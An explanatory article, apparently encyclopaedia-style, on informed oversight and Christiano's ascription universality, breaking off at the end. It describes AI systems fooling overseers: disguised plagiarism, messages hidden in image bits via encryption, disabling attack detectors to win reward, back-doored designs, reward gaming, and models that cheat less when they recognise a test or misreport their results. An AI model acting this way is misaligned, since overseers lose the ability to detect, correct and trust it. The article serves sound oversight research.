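# What an overseer must understand about a model's computation: formal notions of explanation

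## Why watching what a model does may not be enough

In AI safety research, an overseer is the person or process that judges what an AI model does, either during training or once the model is in use. Overseers mostly judge behaviour. They read an answer, run a piece of code or check the result of a task, and give it a score. Since at least 2016, researchers have argued that this can go wrong even when the overseer is careful and clever, because the model may have relied on facts the overseer doesn't know. They call the task of closing this gap in knowledge informed oversight. Formal notions of explanation are attempts to define exactly what an overseer must understand about a model's computation to close it.

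In the simplest setting, an agent (an AI system that chooses actions) produces a paragraph, a chess move or a change to a company's software, and an overseer scores it. Reinforcement learning then uses the score as a reward, adjusting the agent so that high-scoring kinds of action become more likely. Training uses only the score, not what the overseer wanted. If a harmful action looks the same to the overseer as a harmless one, training does not steer the agent away from it, and if the harmful action looks slightly better, training favours it.

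### A novel that may be a copy

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, discussed the problem in 2016 using plagiarism as an example. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, works through a version about fiction. Developers use a large collection of human novels to train a system to write original ones, and a person grades the results. The system may be much less intelligent than the person by most measures, but it can still disguise an existing book with a simple rewriting scheme that defeats a text search. Anyone comparing the two books would see the copying, but the grader has only the new one and doesn't know which existing book to compare it with.

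Suppose a grader would give an honest attempt 5 out of 10 and a disguised copy of a good novel 8, but would give the copy 0 if it knew the source. Originality depends on how a text was written, and the finished text may not show this. The grader here doesn't learn the source, so the copy gets 8 and training moves the system toward copying.

Taylor and colleagues, following Christiano, argue that a smarter overseer would not necessarily solve this, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. They add a clearer but less realistic example. System A makes pictures of cats. The lowest-order bits of each picture, which barely affect how it looks, should be random. System B has to make sure that A isn't hiding messages in those bits for another system, C. If A encrypts its messages with C's public key, they look like random bits to anyone without C's private key. B doesn't have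 that key, so making B smarter doesn't help as long as the encryption holds.

There is a compact formal statement of the difficulty in Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an encyclopaedia-style article. Write U(y) for how good action y really is by the overseer's lights, and B(y) for the score that the overseer gives it. All is well if B(y) is an *efficient* estimate of U(y) relative to the agent. Roughly, this means that nothing the agent has to go on would allow a prediction of which way the score will err. If I stands for all the information available to the agent, the condition is

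E[B(y) | I] = E[U(y) | I] for every action y open to the agent.

The action with the highest expected score then also has the highest expected value. An overseer can often be wrong and still meet this condition, as long as the agent can't predict the errors from the information it has. The plagiarist violates the condition because, given that the text is a copy, the expected score is 8 and the expected value is 0.

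Other examples in the article use a one-way function O, such as the SHA-256 hash, which is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. If the overseer wants strings of the form O(111x), where x can be any string, it can't recognise one by looking at it. But an agent that built the string this way has x, so the overseer can ask for x and check it. The problem is harder if the overseer wants strings that *don't* come from any short x. A bad string can be shown to be bad by revealing its x, but there is no short proof that a good string is good. A commenter under Arbital's article puts the cat pictures in this harder class, and says that the question becomes how to elicit arguments against the agent's own action.

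Christiano suggested training for that directly. The agent would output a report with each action, and its reward would combine the overseer's evaluation with a measure of how informative the report is. For a novel, the report might list the works that the text borrows from. Saunders writes in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that this approach is weak when a good explanation lowers the evaluation, because the two parts of the reward then conflict. The Arbital comment raises a related worry, that the agent would choose actions because there is a lot to report about them. It is also unclear what form the reports should take. A list of borrowed books exposes plagiarism, but not hidden messages or an offence that nobody has thought of yet.

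### Weights, activations and training

The other option is to look at the numbers inside the model. Nearly all current AI models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The *weights* are numbers that determine how strongly each intermediate result counts toward the next. A large model has billions of weights or more, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one input to the next. The *activations* are the intermediate results themselves. The network computes them anew for each input, so they are the closest thing to a record of what the model did with that input.

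*Training* sets the weights. Developers start from random values, run the network on examples or tasks, measure how far the results fall short of some target, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the results. They repeat these steps an enormous number of times, a procedure called gradient descent. Nobody writes down the rules the finished network follows, so developers who want to know them have to find out afterwards.

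How an overseer could check for plagiarism depends on where the copied book is stored. If the system looked the book up in an external database while writing, the overseer can check the log. If the system learned the book's content during training, the content is stored in the weights and there is no lookup in the log, so the overseer would need some way to detect the book's influence from the weights.

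*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a model is trained on and the inputs it receives later. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable about a US army network that learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did suspiciously well because the pictures of Soviet tanks were all taken on a sunny day and those of American tanks on a cloudy one, and the network was sorting them by brightness. It would also have scored perfectly on more test pictures from those two days. Deploying a model can itself cause distribution shift, as when spammers rewrite their messages to get past a filter.

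### Seeing every bit

Christiano later gave an example from computer security. An agent defends a computer system, and the overseer gives it a high reward when there seems to have been no attack. The overseer sees every bit that the agent sees, but this is almost no help, because a sequence of bits can look harmless as it crosses an interface and cause a lot of trouble afterwards. The agent can also earn the reward by disabling whatever would have revealed an attack, since the reward depends on the overseer's impression that nothing happened.

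The agent can learn more than the overseer from the same bits because of how training works. Gradient descent searches a huge space of weights for ones that raise the reward, and understanding better what the bits will do raises it. The overseer can study the same data, but may not find every regularity that training has built into the weights.

It helps to keep apart three things that an overseer could have:

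- The model's outputs. In the security case these are the commands that the agent issued and anything it wrote about them.
- The inputs and the internal numbers, meaning the network traffic, the weights and every activation. Developers can already record all of this for their own models, exactly.
- An understanding of what the numbers mean, for instance that a certain pattern of activations appears when incoming data would open a back door.

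Much of the difficulty lies between the last two. Arbital notes that an overseer who could see the agent's thought processes could use all of the agent's information, but only if they had some understanding of how the agent's mind is put together.

If the overseer gave a low score to every action whose rationale is unclear, the agent would never take actions that work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, while a competitor's agent would. The rule is also hard to state. Every action has some consequences that the overseer understands and many that the overseer doesn't, so there is no clear class of understood actions to approve. Approving the kinds of action that have worked before brings back the original problem, because a past action that fooled the attack detector also looks like one that worked.

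### Overseers with AI help

Researchers often assume that the overseer will have AI systems to help them judge. In *amplification*, a person splits a hard question into smaller ones, gives these to copies of an AI assistant and combines the answers. In *HCH* ("humans consulting HCH"), the idealised form of amplification, a person answers a question by consulting other people, who can consult others in turn, forming a tree. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. Researchers hope, with support from some formal results, that the opponent of a false claim can show the judge what is wrong with it.

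An assisted overseer, meaning the person together with these systems, can check far more than the person alone, which solves part of the problem. Taylor and colleagues distinguish informed oversight from *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems when human feedback is limited. Informed oversight stays hard even when feedback is plentiful, because the system being judged is complex and may be deceptive. A model can also succeed by using complicated regularities in its training data that no short argument or hint would convey. One proposed criterion, ascription universality, therefore requires that some version of the assisted overseer be at least as well informed as any computation it has to judge.

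### Tests that a model recognises

Developers rely on behavioural tests, and in 2026 one model showed why this worries them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, with extra safeguards against misuse on Fable. peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) reports a quick experiment with a honeypot, a test environment that contains a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an extra line at the top of the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

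The author calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from one environment and one wording. If the result holds up, a low cheating rate in an obvious test is weak evidence about the rate anywhere else. Another case in the post resembles the plagiarism example. A grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, and peralice, after skimming what the model had written, blamed bugs in the grader. A closer look showed that the numbers in the code differed slightly from those the model had reported, but enough to matter.

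Reading a model's written reasoning more carefully would not show how often awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Mythos 5, had significant awareness of being tested, which was "not always verbalized". The company has therefore started to examine internal states as well. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) summarises the safety report on Mythos 5.2, which describes an investigator with tools for reading those states and a judge that scores each test transcript from 1 to 10. About 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, meaning that the readouts connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour.

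*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use, where an agent in the middle of a long task runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did *worse* in the tests. Stating that the agent was under evaluation made no significant difference, but describing the evaluation's purpose changed success rates substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong guess about the purpose.

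So the belief that someone is watching does not fully explain why models behave well. This is not reassuring, because a test that understates safety today still predicts behaviour inaccurately. The size and direction of the error seem to depend on how the model interprets the situation, which the output alone may not reveal.

### What a criterion has to specify

Any proposed standard for understanding a model has to specify what the explanation should explain. The target could be a single action, such as writing a novel or issuing a command, the model's behaviour over a range of inputs, or only the chance that the model ever does one particular terrible thing. There is generally less to explain when the target is narrower.

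A formal notion of explanation must also specify who the explanation is for. A person can read words or a diagram, an assisted overseer can work through a much longer explanation, and an algorithm can use a formal account that neither of them could understand.

A criterion must also say how faithful an explanation has to be, and whether that applies on average or in every case. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation agrees with what the model computes. Taylor and colleagues had in mind guarantees as strong as zero significant mistakes after a certain period, because in some settings a single mistake could be catastrophic. Accuracy on average is weaker than it sounds, because training searches for actions that the overseer overrates and so tends to find the places where the overseer's understanding is wrong.

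The last item is the amount of computation required. Suppose that judging an action with the help of an explanation takes ten times as much computation as producing the action. Judging every action then multiplies the total computation by eleven. Judging one in ten only doubles it, if training can work with so few scores.

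## Being at least as well informed as the model

The plagiarism and cat-picture examples show that an overseer needs to know whatever the particular agent knows, which is different from being smarter in general. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano (2019) proposed what he calls a preliminary definition of this property, which he named *ascription universality*. The definition compares a question-answering system A, such as an assisted overseer, with a computation C. C can be anything a computer could run, such as a finished model, part of one, or the whole process that trained it. Roughly, A meets the definition if we should be willing to trust A's answers over any belief that someone could reasonably attribute to C.

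### What A believes and what C believes

Christiano determines A's beliefs by asking A questions in a fixed language, such as English with arbitrarily long compound terms, and taking the answers at face value. If A answers that there are probably infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two), that counts as A's belief. With English as the fixed language, this method would give wrong results for somebody who speaks only Spanish, as it would for somebody who lies. But people who rely on an overseer can only use what it tells them, so counting only what A will state does little harm.

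We can't rely on asking C what it believes, because most computations don't answer questions and a deceptive one would answer falsely. Christiano therefore allows many ways of inferring a computation's beliefs. One is to look at C's answers, in whatever encoding it uses, and work out which beliefs would explain them. Another is to treat C as trying to achieve something. For example, if a chess program gives up a pawn and we assume it is trying to win, we can infer that it expects to do well afterward, or that it puts a certain value on a pawn.

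Another approach is to look at what C's output depends on. Suppose C prints 1 when given 113327, and would have printed 0 if that number had not been prime. Then C in some sense "knows" that 113327 is prime. Christiano isn't sure that anyone can make this precise, because 113327 could not have failed to be prime, so it is unclear what "would have" means here.

All these methods also work on part of C, or on C under particular conditions. If a model answers the same question differently in English and in Spanish, we can ascribe two sets of beliefs to it. Christiano requires A to do better than both sets, and doesn't try to find out which one is real.

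The only restriction is that the ascription procedure must be "reasonable". Christiano doesn't define the word, but gives the guideline that the procedure shouldn't do the hard work itself. For example, a procedure could take the output of a program that prints the time of day and turn it into a share-price forecast by running a detailed model of the market. The forecast may be excellent, but we shouldn't credit the program with the knowledge in it, because all of that knowledge comes from the procedure.

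Ascribing arbitrary beliefs to C doesn't make A's task any harder, because C is only hard to compete with if it does work that makes its beliefs accurate. When a commenter asked whether a program that adds two numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition, Christiano replied that you could say so, or could equally say it has beliefs about which operations will please God.

### Why accuracy is the wrong comparison

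A can be better informed than C without having a more accurate estimate of every quantity. No realistic A could be more accurate on every quantity, because learning something true can make particular estimates worse. Suppose a die has landed on 5. Someone who knows nothing about the throw puts the chance that the number is above 3 at 1/2. Someone who has learned that the number is odd has only 1, 3 and 5 left, and puts the chance at 1/3. The second person is better informed, but their estimate is further from the truth because 5 is above 3.

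A program can also be accurate by luck. If two programs print opposite answers to an unsolved problem, one of them is right, and so is more accurate than a mathematician who has studied the problem for years and is still unsure. But nobody would have had a reason to rely on that program's answer.

This suggests comparing knowledge, or justified belief, in place of accuracy. Christiano says he has no idea how to define either, and works with trust. He brings in a third set of beliefs, which belong to an onlooker: you, say, or the engineers who are deciding whether to rely on A. A's beliefs *dominate* C's, for this onlooker, if

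𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. The symbols mean the following.

- 𝔼 gives the onlooker's estimate of any quantity, 𝔼¹ gives A's, and 𝔼² gives the one ascribed to C. We can picture 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² as infinite tables with a number for every quantity.
- X is the quantity in question. Bounded means that it stays within fixed limits. For a yes-or-no question X is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and an estimate of X is then a probability.
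- Φ is a piece of information about the two tables, for instance that A's estimate of X is around 30% and C's is around 90%. The vertical bar means "given that".

The left side is the onlooker's estimate of X after learning Φ. The right side is what the onlooker, after learning Φ, expects A's estimate of X to be. Dominance requires the two sides to be equal, whatever the onlooker has learned about A's and C's beliefs.

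Christiano calls a property "nice" if it is simple to define and open in the product topology. Whenever an open property holds, a finite number of entries from the tables, each read with some small margin of error, are enough to show that it holds. For example, "A's estimate lies between 29% and 31%" is open, but "A's estimate is exactly 30%" is not.

Suppose C has designed a piece of hardware, and X is whether the design has a hidden flaw. A puts the chance of a flaw at 30%, and the belief ascribed to C is 90%. The onlooker put it at 10% before hearing from either.

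| What the onlooker learns | The onlooker's new estimate | Consistent with dominance? |
|---|---|---|
| A about 30%, C about 90% | about 30% | Yes |
| A about 30%, C about 90% | 60%, halfway between them | No: C still counts once A's view is known |
| A about 30%, C about 90% | 90% | No: the onlooker goes by C |
| A about 30%, C about 90% | 10%, as before | No: the onlooker doesn't trust A |
| Only that C is about 90% | 70%, expecting A to be at 70% too | Yes |
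| Only that C is about 90% | 70%, expecting A to be at 30% | No |

Dominance allows the onlooker to learn from C, as the fifth row shows. C's 90% can alarm the onlooker, as long as the onlooker expects A to have taken the same alarm into account. Going halfway is sensible if C may have noticed something that A missed, but in that case A doesn't dominate C. A single reaction of the right kind is little evidence of dominance, because the equation has to hold for every X and every nice Φ.

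Dominance depends on the descriptions of A's and C's computations as well as on their outputs. Two programs can produce identical estimates, one through hours of analysis and the other because somebody typed in a guess. An onlooker who knows this may trust only the first program's estimates.

### One overseer for each computation

No single A can dominate every C, because there are computations of any degree of sophistication. Christiano therefore uses a family of question-answerers, written A[C], with one member for each computation. The full definition is then as follows:

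> A family A[·] is ascription universal, relative to an onlooker's beliefs 𝔼 and a language L, if for every computation C, the beliefs A[C] states in L dominate, relative to 𝔼, the beliefs that any reasonable procedure ascribes to C.

In the idealised version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is. For instance, a debate with perfect debaters might run for more rounds when C is more complex. In the practical version, A[C] can also use C itself as a hint. If C is the training of a neural network, the debaters might have access to the network's weights and activations throughout training. Christiano wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C, since overseers that need vastly more computation than the models they judge would be of little use. One form of this target is that an idealised tree of human consultants with some constant multiple of a budget dominates the same kind of tree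 with the original budget.

C's opinion can matter even if the onlooker doesn't understand C's methods. In Christiano's example, C searches through simple programs for one that labels a set of training images well, then runs it on a new image. The onlooker has no idea how the program works but has good reason to expect it to be right, because it did well on the training images. A therefore can't ignore the program and, to meet the requirement, has to know whatever its methods imply about the new image. Some kinds of reasoning make this very hard.

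### From dominance to safe oversight

Suppose A does dominate C, where C is now an agent choosing an action, and let U(a) be how good action a really is. The argument that A can then safely oversee C has four premises.

1. A scores each action by its own honest estimate of how good the action is, so that the score of a is 𝔼¹[U(a)].
2. Training has worked, and the agent chooses the action that A scores highest.
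3. If the agent's choice relies on a fact that nobody has pointed out, such as a back door in a design, then some reasonable procedure ascribes a belief in that fact to the agent.
4. A's beliefs dominate all such beliefs, from our point of view.

Say that the agent chose a over some alternative b. Let X be the difference U(a) − U(b), and let Φ be the information that A scores a above b, along with anything we have found out about the agent's beliefs. Then dominance gives

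𝔼[U(a) − U(b) | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[U(a)] − 𝔼¹[U(b)] | Φ] > 0.

So we expect a to be better than b, and learning what the agent believed doesn't change that. The equation has the same form as Arbital's condition that an overseer's score should be an efficient estimate relative to the agent, except that the expectation is ours and the information is about beliefs ascribed to the agent.

In the plagiarism case, the agent copies a good novel, and a reasonable procedure ascribes to it 99% confidence that the text is a copy. If we learned that the agent believed this, we would be nearly sure of it too. Dominance then requires us to expect that A is also nearly sure, so we expect A to score the text close to 0, whereas the uninformed grader gave it 8.

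The same goes for an agent that plans to trick A. Christiano gives the example of a C that proposes a computer design with a back door for an attacker. If the back door will work, A[C] knows about it. C might also exploit a predictable mistake in A's reasoning, such as a habit of overlooking certain consequences, but then A[C] knows about the mistake too. So we don't expect the trick to succeed.

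A commenter asked whether "expect" here means a probability above one half. Christiano replied that the claim is much stronger than any fixed probability of failure. If C is up to something and A can't tell, then the fact that C is up to something gives us no evidence that anything bad is about to happen. He accepts that C will sometimes trick A by luck, when C makes an assumption that A considers silly but that turns out to be right. Somebody who searches through enough computations may find one that is bound to get lucky. He proposes applying the definition to the whole search, so that A has to dominate the process that selected the computation.

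The third premise also needs this remedy. Hubinger (2019), in *Nuances with ascription universality*, imagines a deceptive AI system and a plain lookup table that lists the system's output in every situation. The table takes the same harmful actions but does no thinking, so an ascription procedure that examines only its internal workings finds no deceptive belief, and the table passes as safe. Nobody will build a table that large, but Hubinger argues that training could leave something like it in an ordinary network, for instance when a powerful system trains a smaller one to imitate it. In a reply under the post, Christiano agreed that the table is easy to dominate, and said that the overseer needs to dominate the process that produced it. This makes practical oversight harder, because even perfect tools for reading a finished network would not be enough if nobody could read its training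 in the same way.

The second premise fails when the agent meets new situations in which nobody scores its actions. Dominance doesn't fix this, because an agent may not yet have any belief about what it would do there.

### Whose trust counts

Dominance depends on the beliefs of the onlooker assessing it. Christiano writes that a debate judged by Paul may be universal from Paul's perspective, but a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from his perspective unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. Similarly, Google's engineers might conclude that their AI serves a user's interests, while the user disagrees because they have different beliefs. Christiano thinks this is normal for any product.

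He also defends the reliance on belief by arguing that people worry about AI because they expect something bad to happen, so a technique that removes the grounds for this expectation has dealt with the problem that motivated them. But an onlooker may be calm out of ignorance, and the definition excludes only one kind of ignorance. Trust in A has to survive every nice fact about A's and C's beliefs, so an onlooker who would abandon A on seeing what C believes doesn't count as trusting A. Φ contains only these facts. If an outside engineer finds the back door by experiment, the onlooker may still abandon A, and dominance doesn't rule out such a discovery.

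A more technical complaint came from Wei Dai, a commenter under Christiano's post. Suppose the onlooker has just thought of a random number. The onlooker is certain of it whatever Φ says, so the equation holds only if A is certain of it too. In general A must know every fact that the onlooker knows, however irrelevant it is to C. Wei Dai suggested a different condition:

𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X]] = 𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X], Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

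In words, once the onlooker knows A's estimate of X, further facts about A's and C's beliefs make no difference. For the random number, both sides are equal because the onlooker already knows the number.

Christiano's counterexample combines something only the onlooker knows with something only A and C know. Suppose there are two designs, and the onlooker thinks each has a 50% chance of being flawed. A and C know which designs are flawed, and the onlooker has privately decided to build the second. X is whether the onlooker's chosen design is flawed. If exactly one design is flawed, A has to say 50%, since A doesn't know which one the onlooker chose. The onlooker also says 50% after hearing A's answer. But if the onlooker then learns that A considers the second design flawed, the onlooker's estimate rises to 100%. Wei Dai's condition therefore fails, even though C knows nothing about the designs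 that A doesn't. So the condition still requires A to know what the onlooker knows.

The onlooker could tell A which design it will be. That works for facts people can write down, but not for know-how they can't put into words. Such know-how is also a problem for proposals that protect the humans inside A from manipulation by limiting what they can read, because, as Christiano points out, some of a person's knowledge comes out only when they see a large amount of material. An A limited in this way knows less than an ordinary onlooker, so it can be universal only from the point of view of a weaker one.

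A weaker onlooker's trust is not obviously reassuring. One commenter objected that, by default, you shouldn't trust a perspective poorer than your own. Christiano replied with the example of someone convincing you that, if you didn't know much chemistry, you would expect a certain AI to produce good outcomes. He thinks you should be pretty happy with this, because although the AI might cause a disaster that a chemist would foresee, overall you shouldn't expect one. But that expectation would be unreliable if training had favoured actions whose dangers only a chemist could see. Christiano concedes that needing a statement about what a less informed onlooker would expect is "an artifact of a deficient definition", and he expects to replace the definition before anyone has to depend on a weak onlooker.

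### Beliefs that we put there ourselves

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected to the ascription step in another comment under Christiano's post. He had argued earlier that nobody can deduce what an agent wants from its behaviour alone, even with a preference for simple explanations, because a different goal combined with a different kind of irrationality can always explain the same behaviour. He thinks beliefs have the same problem. For example, a losing chess move fits a player who wanted to win and thought the move was good, but it also fits a player who wanted to lose and knew it was bad. Armstrong concludes that we would be *prescribing* beliefs to the agent.

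Christiano's reply to the commenter who asked about addition gives part of an answer. He does not assume there is a fact about what a system believes. A has to compete with every reasonable ascription of beliefs at once, so it doesn't matter that behaviour fits several sets of beliefs. In the chess example, A must do at least as well as both the player who thought the move was good and the one who knew it was bad.

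The limits on what counts as a reasonable ascription matter. If they are too generous, an ascription procedure can solve hard problems on its own, as with the clock and the share prices, and no A could match the beliefs it ascribes. If they are too strict, a plan that C is carrying out may not count as a belief, and the third premise of the oversight argument fails. Christiano calls the choice of limits the biggest source of informality in his definition. An overseer who wanted to *prove* dominance for a real model would have to settle that choice first.

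### An overseer that doubts itself

The dominance equation also resembles Reflection, a much older principle in philosophy, under which you should adopt t as your own probability for something if you learn that it is an expert's probability. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) argue in *Deference Done Better* that principles of this type become inconsistent when the expert is *modest*, meaning less than certain of being worth deferring to.

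A related difficulty is that dominance can fail when the question is about A's own judgments. Let X be the statement that A, if asked about the hardware design, would put the chance of a flaw above 50%, and let Φ be the information that X is true. An onlooker who learns Φ is certain of X, so dominance requires the onlooker to expect A to be certain of it too. But A may be unsure how its own long investigation would come out, and give X a probability of only 80%. The two sides of the equation are then 1 and 0.8. The problem is worse if the answer to a question is yes exactly when A gives "yes" a probability below 50%, because any probability A gives is then off by at least 0.5.

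Christiano expected trouble with quantities that concern A's own behaviour, which is one reason for the requirement that Φ be nice. That requirement isn't enough here, since "above 50%" is an open property. A theorem in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) shows how much more care a rigorous version might need. It concerns a reasoner that keeps improving its probabilities for mathematical statements and trusts its own later opinions. The reasoner conditions on its later probability using a weight that rises steadily from 0 to 1 across a narrow band just above p, and the theorem guarantees only that its present estimate, weighted in this way, is approximately p or more. The paper calls the version with a sharp cut-off, where the reasoner conditions on its later probability being above p, "false and undesirable".

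The alternative that Dorst and colleagues propose is that deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision with their opinions instead of your own. A principle called total trust expresses this in probabilities. If you learn that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t too:

𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X] ≥ t] ≥ t.

*A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) separates a local form of the principle, about particular questions, from a global form that covers every quantity. The post *Local Trust* explains that the local form, totally trusting someone on a question, is equivalent to expecting their estimates to be at least as accurate as your own on any reasonable measure of accuracy. A can meet this version of the accuracy requirement because it concerns only expected accuracy.

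Total trust allows for a slightly miscalibrated expert, like a forecaster in *Local Trust*. Suppose a reviewer of hardware designs puts the chance of a flaw at 10%, 60% or 90%, equally often, and the true rates are 5%, 55% and 95%. When the reviewer says 60%, you should believe 55%, so Reflection fails. But suppose scrapping a design is worthwhile only if the chance of a flaw is above 57%. Without the reviewer, you would put the chance at about 52% and never scrap anything. The reviewer scraps designs at 60%, which is a small mistake, and at 90%, which is a large gain. Handing over the decision before you hear the number is therefore better than deciding alone, and with any other threshold it would be at least as good.

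Oversight mostly requires this kind of trust, since A's judgement is meant to decide which actions the agent is rewarded for. But unlike dominance, total trust in A allows C's opinion to still be informative once you know A's, and C might be using exactly that information against A. *Local Trust* notes that even when someone is better in every way, you can sometimes improve on their judgement by combining it with your own. A suitable condition would have to ensure that the onlooker still totally trusts A after learning what C believes. Nobody seems to have reformulated ascription universality in this way.

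### Newer definitions

Hubinger's variant is the closest to the original. He calls a system ascription universal if its explicit beliefs contain just as much information, relative to what we know now, as any other way of ascribing beliefs to it. This compares a system with itself, so it is a definition of transparency, while Christiano's compares an overseer with every computation up to some level of complexity. Christiano replied under Hubinger's post that the variant was probably the better approach in the long run, though a little harder to use in his own arguments. He added that Geoffrey Irving, then a colleague at OpenAI, had been calling a similar property "belief closure". Later writers have mostly explained or restated the 2019 definition, and the word "reasonable" is still undefined.

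There is more exact work on the related problem of training an AI system to report what it believes. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which, with probabilities attached. An answer is *honest* if it gives the most probable value according to the agent's own model and observations, and *truthful* if it is correct. For example, a football referee who believes a linesman's mistaken offside call and rules accordingly is honest but not truthful.

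Friedl and colleagues rely on a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that choose nearly optimally however their environment shifts. In almost all environments of a certain type, such an agent must have learned a close approximation of the environment's true causal model. This gives a principled way to ascribe beliefs to a very capable agent from its behaviour. But it covers only cases where the agent's decision affects nothing except its own reward, and it assumes that we know what the agent is trying to achieve, which Armstrong doubts.

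Friedl and colleagues' main result concerns A's answers, which Christiano takes at face value. For example, a system might be trained to judge whether code is correct, with a human engineer's verdicts as feedback. Even if every verdict during training is right, the system could learn either to report whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. Both would score perfectly in training, and they would differ only on code subtle enough to fool the engineer. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method does not favor one equally capable system over another, and the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside training, the method may produce the system that predicts the evaluator. Someone who knows that A was trained this way therefore has a reason not to trust its answers in exactly the cases where a human would go wrong.

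The theorem covers training that depends only on behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on a model's internals as one option. They assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables and use the same names for them. Christiano's definition doesn't, since A has to put into English even beliefs that C holds in its own concepts. Friedl and colleagues leave open what an honest answer would be when the agent is asked about something that has no counterpart in its model of the world.

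## Kinds of reasoning that are hard for an overseer to match

An appendix to *Towards formalizing universality* uses four kinds of reasoning to test the requirement that an overseer A dominate a computation C, so that we would still go by A's beliefs after learning C's. Christiano warns that the discussion is extremely informal.

In three of the cases, C works like the image-labelling search described earlier. It searches for a program, f, that correctly answers old questions with known answers, then runs f on new ones. Christiano's candidate for A is HCH, the idealised tree of human consultants, which he assumes has access to the old questions and answers.

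### Rules that anyone can follow

Suppose f reasons in short steps from a description of the situation, using rules that the search found. Christiano's examples are the rules of poker and a rule that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. Using these rules, f might conclude that Bob is bluffing, and we would ascribe that belief to C.

To catch up, A follows f's deductions on the old questions and checks how well the rules account for the known answers. A can then use Bayes' theorem to work out how far to trust the rules, and apply them to the new question. Suppose A at first gives the rules a one in a thousand chance of being right, and they lead to the right answer on all 20 yes-or-no questions in the record. Guessing would do that about once in a million times, so the odds move from about a thousand to one against the rules to about a thousand to one in their favour. This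 works however large C's search was, as long as A's starting probabilities are sensible. If C tried a million rival sets of rules, they can't all have started with a chance of one in a thousand.

We would come to trust the rules in the same way ourselves, so C has no further insight that A could miss. But A has to understand the terms the search used to express the rules. Christiano notes that deductions could also use alien concepts, which would require an extra step.

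### A room simulated atom by atom

Now let f be a physics program that sets up the situation, computes how things will move, and uses the result to answer the question. A can test the physics on the old questions, just as it tested the rules of poker, and then compute every physical quantity that f computes.

This may still leave A well short of what f "knows". In Christiano's extreme example, f simulates, atom by atom, a room with Alice and Bob in it. The positions of the atoms in a sense determine whether Bob is angry and whether Alice has noticed. It isn't clear that we can reasonably ascribe beliefs about Bob's anger or Alice's noticing it to C, because working out facts about people from facts about atoms may take most of the effort. Christiano assumes for the moment that we can.

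To match these beliefs, A needs a *bridging hypothesis*, which links low-level facts to high-level ones. For example, a certain cluster of atoms might be Bob, and certain pressure waves in the air nearby might be his speech. A can test this hypothesis too. If witnesses reported that Bob asked for a glass of water, and the simulated pressure waves match those words, the hypothesis has explained something that the physics alone did not. After enough successes, A can trust the hypothesis and use it to learn things about Bob that nobody recorded.

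A has to find the hypothesis first, though. Christiano hopes this isn't much harder than finding the physics. The search picked this physics because it gave right answers to questions about high-level things, so f must already contain part of the link. But it may contain only the part needed to answer the old questions. If those were all about where Bob was standing, f's successes give A little information about how to read his mood.

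### A matrix that nobody can interpret

Christiano worries most about methods that work well but that nobody understands. In his example, f forecasts whether the stock market will go up today. It fills in a large square matrix M and reports the top-left entry as the probability. Among the many matrices that satisfy its constraints, f picks the one with the largest log determinant, a standard quantity that anyone can compute from the matrix.

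The numbers have a meaning, although f never states it. Each row stands for a yes-or-no property of the world, written X(0), X(1), X(2) and so on, where X(0) is that the market goes up. X(i) is 1 if the property holds and 0 if it doesn't. Each entry is then an estimate of the chance that two properties both hold:

M(i, j) = E[X(i) · X(j)].

On the diagonal, M(j, j) is just the probability of X(j). This reading explains f's constraints:

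- If the input implies that X(i) is true, then M(i, j) = M(j, j), because "both hold" now means the same as "X(j) holds".
- If X(i) and X(j) together imply X(k), then M(i, j) ≤ M(i, k).
- The expected value of a square, such as (2X(1) − 3X(2))², can't be negative. Mathematicians call a matrix that meets this condition positive semidefinite.

A isn't told about the properties and sees only a grid, some odd constraints and a good track record. Christiano chose this example partly because there is an argument that the beliefs in such a matrix should tend to be accurate, but he doesn't think A can rely on having that argument. Finding the argument may be much harder than finding f, an understandable version may be much longer than f, and other methods that work may have no such argument.

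So A has to learn from f's record, which is direct evidence only for the number in the corner. The hard part is working out what the other numbers mean and whether to believe them. For instance, one row might represent whether a large bank is about to fail. A again needs a bridging hypothesis, this time to link rows to properties.

Christiano suggests how A might come to believe the right one. "f makes good predictions" is improbable before A sees any data, because f is complicated and most complicated programs predict nothing. A will therefore look for an explanation that was more probable to begin with. It might consider these two:

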